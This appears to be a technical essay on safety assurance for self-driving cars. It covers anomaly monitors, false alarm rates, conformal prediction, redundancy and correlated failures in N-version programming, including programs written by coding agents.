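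Monitoring a network's confidence misses many errors, because networks are often confident when they are wrong. With obstacle detectors, an object that the network misses may also leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence for the monitor to check (*TRIM*, 2026). Some engineers instead train several networks and look for disagreement among them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider this kind of estimate insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

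**Energy and density scores** measure how much support an input has overall. Up to its sign, the energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 6.0, while raw scores of 1, −4 and −5 give 1.0. The proportion for pedestrian is 0.99 in both cases because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. The lower energy score therefore shows that the second image has much weaker evidence for every class. A density method instead fits a probability distribution to the training data and raises an alarm when a new input falls where that distribution has low density.

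**Distance in feature space** uses the numbers computed by one of the network's inner layers, called features. Before the car goes on the road, the engineer records the features of every training image and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new image with features h, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

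This works roughly like counting standard deviations. A deviation of 5 is large for a feature that normally varies by 1, but small for one that varies by 10. Another version measures the distance to the nearest few training images.

**Neuron activation patterns** give a simpler test. The engineer records the lowest and highest value each neuron takes across the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. Guérin and colleagues found that these ranges work better if the engineer first removes the training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000, but these were often outliers that widened the ranges. Removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably reducing precision. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*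 (2026) proposes a related check, which discards an output if the meaningful features that the network normally relies on are absent. The check is meant to catch confident answers that these features don't support, even when the image looks valid.

**Disagreement with sensor readings predicted from physics** can reveal a fault. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, the next reading, a tenth of a second later, should be about 29 metres. A reading of 22 metres suggests a fault if the sensor is usually accurate to half a metre. Hodge and colleagues describe a filter of this kind for vehicle positioning, which also adjusts its estimate of the sensor's noise as it runs. The method is good at finding broken sensors, but it can't help with a pedestrian whom no sensor has reported, because there is no reading to compare with a prediction.

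No type of anomaly detector is best in every setting. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scoring methods on images in which no method performed best across all datasets and networks, though plain output confidence did best overall.

### Why a 5% false alarm rate is too high

The detection rate is the share of hazardous frames on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless frames on which it does. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, summarises this trade-off in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

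A car has to run its monitor at a single threshold, so researchers also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares monitors on nine kinds of anomaly and finds that, for one of them, the monitor with fewer false alarms at that threshold has the lower AUROC.

Suppose a car's camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 frame in 10,000 is hazardous. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would correctly flag about 3 hazardous frames an hour and raise about 1,800 false alarms.

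| | Frames per hour | Alarms per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous | 3.6 | 3.6 × 0.95 = 3.4 |
| Harmless | 35,996.4 | 35,996.4 × 0.05 = 1,800 |

The car gets a false alarm every two seconds, and only about one alarm in 530 is real. This happens even though the monitor's published rates are correct, because harmless frames are so common that even a small share of them far outnumbers the hazardous ones. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

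The monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a run of three would have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, which gives about 4.5 false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. A real hazard that stays in view for one second fills ten frames and is almost certain to produce a run of three.

False alarms are not independent, because a strange billboard looks just as strange in the next frame. If the 1,800 false alarms came from 60 billboards, each in view for three seconds, then waiting for three alarms in a row would still leave 60 false alarms an hour. Missed hazards persist in the same way. If the monitor gives a low score to a person in a dark coat, it will probably do so in every frame, and averaging the scores will not correct this systematic error because averaging removes only random noise.

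A more refined monitor keeps a running total that rises when the latest error looks more typical of an unfamiliar situation than a familiar one, and otherwise falls, though never below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as detecting a change in a sequence of errors, which are the differences between where a program predicted nearby road users would go and where they went. The two measures of performance are the mean time between false alarms and the worst-case average delay before a real alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay.

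### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how much better scores could help by simulating a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images without error. They took three standard collections of small images as the familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets contained new kinds of object, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained deliberate attacks. They tested two networks on each pairing, which made 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could count how many of the network's errors a perfect monitor would catch by rejecting those images.

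Even for new kinds of object, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% is probably much too optimistic for a car, because the result depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches less than 2% of the errors. The rest are errors on familiar images, such as the missed pedestrian at noon.

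Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on all 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently on finding unfamiliar images than on finding errors, so a developer who uses the first ranking to choose a monitor may pick the wrong one. They advise evaluating monitors on the network's actual errors, which is easy to do with labelled data. That seems right, although labelled data contain only the kinds of error someone has thought to collect.

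### When no algorithm can learn to detect anomalies

A monitor has to learn from familiar examples alone, since nobody can collect every unusual thing that might appear on a road. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper. They consider a family of situations, each with a source of familiar inputs, a source of unfamiliar ones and some mixture of the two. Detection is learnable for that family if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar inputs, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available monitor as the training set grows. The algorithm must do this in every situation in the family, at a rate fixed in advance.

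They prove that this is impossible if the family includes every situation, because the same input can come from either source. For example, an almost black frame might show an ordinary unlit road or the side of a dark lorry a metre away. The best response depends on how often each occurs, but the training data contain only the road, so more data of the same kind cannot determine which response is best.

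Even when overlap is ruled out, detection is not learnable if the class of monitors has a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for every input at least one monitor would flag it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable, but there the training examples come from both sides of the boundary. A monitor is trained only on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones could lie in any gap between them. If it rejects everything in those gaps, it will also reject familiar images that were not in the training set.

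Fang and colleagues' companion theorem for AUROC shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. If a class of monitors has capacity d, now measured by how it ranks pairs of inputs, detection is not learnable once there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For a capacity of one million, this threshold is less than a billion, and there are far more possible colour images than that, even at tiny sizes.

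These results rule out a universal monitor but still allow a useful one. Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can succeed if there are only finitely many sources of familiar data and if a single monitor can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source at once. The second condition is plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results turn positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of training data required may vary from case to case. This is more encouraging for research than for certification, because an engineer facing an unknown hazard would not know how much data is enough.

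### Benchmark results for driving and flight

The headline scores for driving are very high. *LARAD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.14% and a false alarm rate of 3.96% at 95% detection on RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs with animals, stones and lost tyres. On another set, Fishyscapes Static, the false alarm rate is 0.04%.

There are several reasons to discount these figures:

- They count pixels, not frames. An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million of them, so 0.04% is still about 840 pixels. If these lie together, they could look like an obstacle.
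- The test sets are small. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) gives the size of RoadAnomaly as 60 images. By the 3/p rule, even a monitor that found the object in all 60 would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 5%.
- Standard benchmarks ignore everything outside the road and pavement, as *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out. A false alarm about a billboard therefore costs nothing in the score.
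- LARAD uses the layout of the scene to judge what is out of place, and it is weak on very small, isolated obstacles.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, more demanding dataset of 12,661 frames, recorded with cameras and a laser scanner in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow, and at night. The researchers placed objects such as ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts on or beside the road, and added others they came across while driving. They conclude that objects not seen in training remain a major challenge for current systems. But the test portion has only two sequences each for night, rain and snow, and the frames within a sequence are far from independent.

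The most informative result comes from aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 new runways, it made an error on 20.2%, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The researchers then added three monitors. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The next compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The last checks whether activations near the network's output stay within their usual ranges. Their published rates imply the following:

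| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network activations | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Of the three monitors, only the one that checks network activations clearly catches more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would. The other two do hardly better than chance. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, but random rejection would also catch errors in proportion to the number of images rejected. With all three monitors running, the network is still wrong on more than one in six of the images that get through. The researchers say that the loss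 of availability from rejecting so many images is too great for safety-critical use.

The monitor of image properties does much better on badly corrupted images. With heavy blur, the network failed on 61.6% of images and the monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right, which is a sensible response to an out-of-focus camera. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, however, the monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors.

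A monitor can also learn directly from errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one on photographs labelled by whether an object detector had missed a person. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two do not match. The researchers measured the share of people found in the images that each monitor accepted, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 5%:

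| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Six unfamiliar styles, average | Rain, snow and fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest training images | 65.1% | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained on errors | 84.5% | 34.2% | 71.4% |

With no monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the everyday photographs, so the standard novelty score contributed almost nothing. Training on errors helped a lot, although part of the gain probably came from rejecting crowded photographs, in which the detector is likely to miss somebody. The advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar styles. Some of these, such as cartoons and tattoos, hardly matter for driving, but bad weather does, and it showed an improvement of about three percentage points.

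### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues class among the methods based on uncertainty, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an engineer collects 999 new images of pedestrians, runs the obstacle detector on each, and sorts the detector's scores from lowest to highest. The car will brake whenever a score is at least as high as the 50th lowest. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the 999, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The car misses the pedestrian only if the new score is among the lowest 50, which has a probability of 5%.

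In general, with n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works or how good it is, but a poor network needs a low threshold, which makes the car brake for shadows. A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 images. This is fewer than the 30,000 demands in the 3/p rule because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, not with 95% confidence for the set actually collected.

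The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in six appears at night, a detector that finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 75% at night still finds 95% overall.

The argument requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. A shift in the data breaks this condition. If the engineer collected the images at noon and the car is driving at dusk, the new score will tend to fall near the bottom of the list, and the car might miss half of the pedestrians while the calculation still gives 5%. Engineers can recalibrate for dusk once they have images of it, but they have no images of a new kind of obstacle. So the guarantee does not hold for the inputs that anomaly detection is supposed to catch.

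The same technique can set the threshold of an anomaly monitor. Calibrating on the scores of familiar images keeps the false alarm rate on such images at or below a chosen level, but does not guarantee how many anomalies the monitor will detect.

### An alarm needs time and a safe response

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the system to act. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If a person steps out 12 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 0.2 seconds. At 10 frames a second, waiting for three alarms in a row uses up those 0.2 seconds and leaves no time for the computer and brakes to respond.

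Sharifi and colleagues try to gain time by forecasting violations of a safety requirement. Their monitor uses a safety metric, which measures how close the vehicle is to breaking the requirement, such as its distance from the edge of a permitted path. A forecasting model uses the metric's recent history, the network's outputs and conditions such as the weather to predict a range of values for the metric over the next few moments. The monitor acts on the pessimistic end of that range. In simulations of lane keeping and runway centreline tracking, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, one of four forecasting models, predicted violations most accurately when the forecast horizon equalled the minimum reaction time.

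This is closer to what passengers care about, and it needs no access to the inside of the network, which a supplier may keep secret. But it suits lane keeping better than obstacle detection. If the obstacle detector misses a pedestrian, its outputs show a clear road, and a forecast based on them probably will too.

The alarm must also trigger a response that is safer than carrying on. Hodge and colleagues mention asking a human operator to intervene or switching to a fallback with reduced performance. A person who gets 1,800 false alarms an hour will soon ignore them, and emergency braking every two seconds would cause rear-end crashes. False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. If the car slows to 5 metres per second after a weak alarm, it can stop in 2.5 metres. If a person then steps out 12 metres ahead, the car has 1.9 seconds to react instead of 0.2. But a false alarm every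 two seconds would keep the car at that low speed.

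## Redundancy: why separate channels fail together

If the obstacle detector misses a pedestrian and no monitor raises an alarm, a second detector might still detect her. But separate channels tend to fail on the same demands, so multiplying their failure rates usually overstates the benefit of redundancy. If two channels each failed on one demand in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail together on only one demand in a million. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 3,000 failure-free demands to support the first figure and 3 million to support the second, so being able to multiply would save a lot of testing. In four experiments described below, majority votes among three programs failed, on average, between 3 and 13 times less often than single programs, which is a useful improvement but far smaller than multiplication usually predicts.

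### Copies, diverse channels and votes

Identical copies of a component protect against random hardware faults. If a car has two computers and a chip burns out in one, the other can still apply the brakes. Chips wear out at different times, so these failures are close to independent. But both computers run the same neural network, so if it fails to detect people in dark coats, both will miss the same person at the same moment.

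Protection against design faults requires diverse channels, which engineers build in different ways, hoping they will contain different faults. The best-known method in software is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on each input, and a voter picks the majority answer.

Copies sometimes help with software faults too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two identical copies of their software slightly out of step. The arrangement tolerated 82% of the software failures, because many of them depended on a rare internal state that the two machines did not share. A car might get a similar benefit from two cameras mounted slightly apart, since the network would process slightly different images. This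 could prevent an error that depends on exact pixel values, but probably not one caused by a dark coat.

The designer also has to choose how many channels must agree before the car brakes. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and brakes for nothing on one clear stretch of road in 1,000. If failures were independent, the options would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | Clear stretches with false braking |
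| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | it reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One-out-of-two | either channel reports one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two-out-of-two | both channels report one | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two channels report one | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

The last row is a majority vote among three channels. The vote fails if both channels in any of the three possible pairs fail, so if each channel has a small failure probability p, the vote's failure probability is about 3p².

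One-out-of-two suits a nuclear reactor's protection system, because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but safe. Sudden braking on a busy road is unsafe, so there is more reason to give a car a third channel. Other systems treat disagreement between channels as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red when its two programs disagree.

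### The beta factor

A single cause can disable several channels even when they consist only of hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Similarly, if two cameras sit behind the same windscreen, fog on the glass blocks the view of both.

The beta factor is a simple way to allow for such common-cause failures. It is the fraction β of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel has a pfd of p, the chance that both fail is roughly

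βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The second channel therefore reduces the pfd by a factor of about 20, compared with 1,000 if the channels were independent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 5% of failures with a shared cause, so an engineer gains more by separating the channels than by adding a third that is vulnerable to the same causes.

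The result is only as accurate as the estimate of β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from past failures, but a new pair of neural networks has no such history. The formula also doesn't explain why two programs that share no parts often fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project and required each program to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and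 compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

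Shared teaching does not explain the common failures either. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on about two of the same inputs, but both failed on 325. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with other programs.

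Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear.

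In other projects, the specification was a major source of shared faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with reactor protection software in which the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing removes many of the mistakes that individual programmers make, but it is less good at finding mistakes in the specification they all work from.

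Bishop also gives a reason why the effect Knight and Leveson found may be unusually large. The launch specification joins many conditions with "or", so a program that gets one condition wrong can still produce the right output when another condition is true. An error becomes visible only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Unrelated errors can therefore appear together, and Bishop thinks the launch problem may be close to a worst case for this.

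### Why independent teams write dependent programs

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains these results without assuming that the teams influence each other. It assumes only that some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and colleagues describe it as follows.

Suppose a very large number of teams each write a program for the same task. The difficulty θ(x) of a demand x is the fraction of these programs that fail on it. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², because the teams worked independently.

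In service, the demand is also random, so the engineer has to average over all demands. The average pfd of one program is p = E[θ]. The chance that both programs fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ)

The first equality is the definition of variance rearranged. Since a variance cannot be negative, the pair's probability of failure is greater than p² unless every demand is equally difficult.

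Suppose 1% of demands each have a 10% chance of making a program fail, and the rest never do. One program then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and the probability that two such programs both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

| Programs that must all fail | Model | If failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
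| Three | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

When the first program fails, the demand must be one of the difficult 1%, so the second program has a 10% chance of failing too, rather than 0.1%. The beta factor β is therefore about 0.1, even though the two programs share no parts.

The model can overstate the benefit of N-version programming because it assumes that the teams are completely independent, while real teams may read the same textbook or the same ambiguous sentence in the specification. The model also describes an average over all the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would require writing the program many times.

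Engineers therefore have to measure how reliable a pair is, subject to the usual limits of testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. A pair of programs needs as many failure-free demands as a single program to support the same probability of failure on demand, so redundancy does not shorten the tests. It may be possible to avoid such long tests if one channel is simple enough to have no faults.

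### Making the channels fail on different demands

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or, in a car, different sensors. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if demands that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if 1% of demands are difficult for A and a completely different 1% are difficult for B, the two programs never fail together. If a tenth of each method's difficult demands are also difficult for the other, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁵.

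Negative dependence can occur. Bishop describes two faulty reactor programs that should each output 0 or 1. When the first was wrong it always gave 1, and when the second was wrong it always gave 0, so at least one was right on every input. But other pairs of faults from the same project were strongly positively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

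Using two different methods is still better, on average, than using one method twice in a one-out-of-two system, provided that both methods produce equally reliable programs. Otherwise, the worse method can take away more reliability than the diversity adds. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure from a software design fault in any system built this way, but they thought the evidence was too limited to show how much the diversity had helped.

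### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming has been expensive because each extra version needed its own team. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

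Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent, so the independence assumption fails for coding agents as well. Majority voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, across all 17,296 possible groups.

One geometry mistake largely explains both results. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a plain mistake, since whether points fit inside a circle is not ambiguous.

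The published figures fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as 31% of groups do. That gives a mean of about 131 failures per group, which matches the published mean. In the other 69%, the correct programs outvote any faulty one. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut them by a factor of more than 1,000, to a mean of about 0.3 per group.

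Much of the improvement also came from outvoting a single bad program. The worst one failed on 10,469 inputs, and removing it alone would reduce the mean for single programs from 387 failures to 173. The share with no observed failures rose only from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups. Voting protects well against an unusually bad program when nobody knows which one it is, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

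Earlier experiments found gains of a similar size, according to Littlewood and colleagues for the first row and Bishop for the next two:

| Experiment | Average reduction in failures from a vote among three |
| --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson, launch decisions | About 10 times |
| NASA, inertial guidance | 4 times |
| University of Iowa and Rockwell, flight control | 13 times |
| Ron and colleagues, launch decisions by coding agents | 3 times |

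Results vary widely around these averages. In the NASA experiment, at least 60% of the groups masked every failure, while one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested more tasks with simpler prompting. They had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining solutions passed every further test. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

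The choice of model mattered most. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible improvement with three programs and 24% with five. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The best pairing of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 98%, so a developer who can identify the best model may be better off using it alone.

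Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying error of relying on a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

It is not clear whether stronger models will make better partners. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways, but they did not test the largest models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Goel and colleagues in which language models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

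### Ensembles of neural networks and attacks that transfer

An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs the system combines. Suppose a developer trains five obstacle detectors on the same images, each from a different random starting point. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this is like hiring five teams from the same population, and θ(x) is the chance that a detector trained this way misses the obstacle in x. The ensemble helps with errors that vary from one training run to the next. But if the training images contain hardly anyone in a dark coat, all five networks will probably have trouble detecting such people.

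Littlewood and Miller's extension suggests giving the networks different training data or different sensors. Buying the second detector from another company may not be enough. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors can learn from overlapping public data and so share blind spots. He argues that independence has to be measured for each pair of systems rather than inferred from who built them. His subject is AI models that write and check software, but the same problem can arise when two suppliers of car software train on the same collections of road images.

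Attacks are worse than natural failures because the attacker chooses the demand. In the earlier example, two programs fail together on one random demand in 10,000. An attacker who can recognise the difficult demands and present only those would raise this to one in 100. Once the attacker finds one image that defeats both networks, they can use it every time. An attack transfers if an input designed to fool one network also fools another, and Ghanem lists such transfer among the consequences of building models from a common base. A pattern printed on a jacket might therefore defeat all five cameras' networks. It would barely affect the shape measured by a lidar, which finds distances by timing reflected laser pulses.

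### Cameras, lidar and radar

Using different types of sensor is the most promising kind of diversity for a car because they fail for different physical reasons. A camera needs light, while lidar and radar emit their own signals. Radar also works well in bad weather. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists many causes of faults that affect more than one type of sensor. Fog and rain scatter both the light that reaches a camera and the pulses from a lidar, and temperature changes can put both lidar and radar out of calibration. The researchers have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, so developers can test how their systems respond to these faults before they occur on the road.

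Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide a direct measurement of how often cameras and lidar fail together. They ran one camera-only detector and one lidar-only detector on the same driving scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results imply the following miss rates:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
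| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both detectors get worse with distance, but even within each distance band they miss the same objects more often than chance would predict, probably because small or partly hidden objects are hard for both. The camera is still well worth adding to the lidar, because within 10 metres it cuts the share of objects missed from 15.6% to 5.2%.

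These percentages are much higher than a real braking system's pfd would be. They include objects that are far away or nowhere near the car's path, and they treat each frame separately, although a car sees most obstacles in many frames. An object also counts as missed if the detector puts it in the wrong place, which penalizes cameras because they judge distance poorly. The excess over independence is more informative than the rates themselves, but it too could differ for obstacles that require braking.

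The two sensors have different weaknesses. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector and 14.3% only by the lidar detector. For trucks, the figures were 2.9% and 24.2%. But both detectors missed the same 37.1% of pedestrians.

Most recent systems combine camera and lidar data inside one neural network, which learns how much weight to give each sensor. This can be more accurate than either sensor alone, but the combined network is a single channel, and a fault in it can make good data from both sensors useless. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can look up, before deployment, how much weight such a network will give each sensor in a given place. A one-out-of-two arrangement would need separate camera and lidar detectors, each able to trigger the brakes, and it would brake unnecessarily more often.

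Two separate detectors would still be built to the same specification, so an error in it, such as an instruction to ignore objects under 30 cm tall, would cause both to miss the same objects.

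## Could one method be enough?

Nobody has shown that a single method can make a car safe enough for city streets, and there are good reasons to doubt that one could. A proof takes the specification as given, so it can't protect against an error in the specification, and neither can two detectors. Every other method has its own gap. For much simpler systems, a single proof may come close to being enough.

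### The argument in three premises

1. Each method works only where a particular assumption holds.
2. On open roads, each assumption breaks in at least one failure mode.
3. The assumptions break often enough, and with bad enough results, to exceed the failure rate that the safety target allows.

If all three premises are true, no single method can meet the target.

Formal verification assumes that the specification and the model of the world are correct. Anomaly detection assumes that dangerous inputs look different from the training data. Redundancy assumes that the channels fail for separate reasons. Testing assumes that the test situations resemble those the car will meet.

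The need for these assumptions follows from how the methods work, but finding out whether the assumptions fail on real roads, and how often, takes data. There is plenty of evidence that they fail. For example, separately written programs share mistakes, and neural networks make errors on images that look ordinary. It is much harder to say how often they fail.

Suppose a method works perfectly whenever its assumption holds. Let q be the share of demands on which the assumption fails, and r the chance that the car then doesn't brake. The probability of failure on demand is

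pfd = q × r

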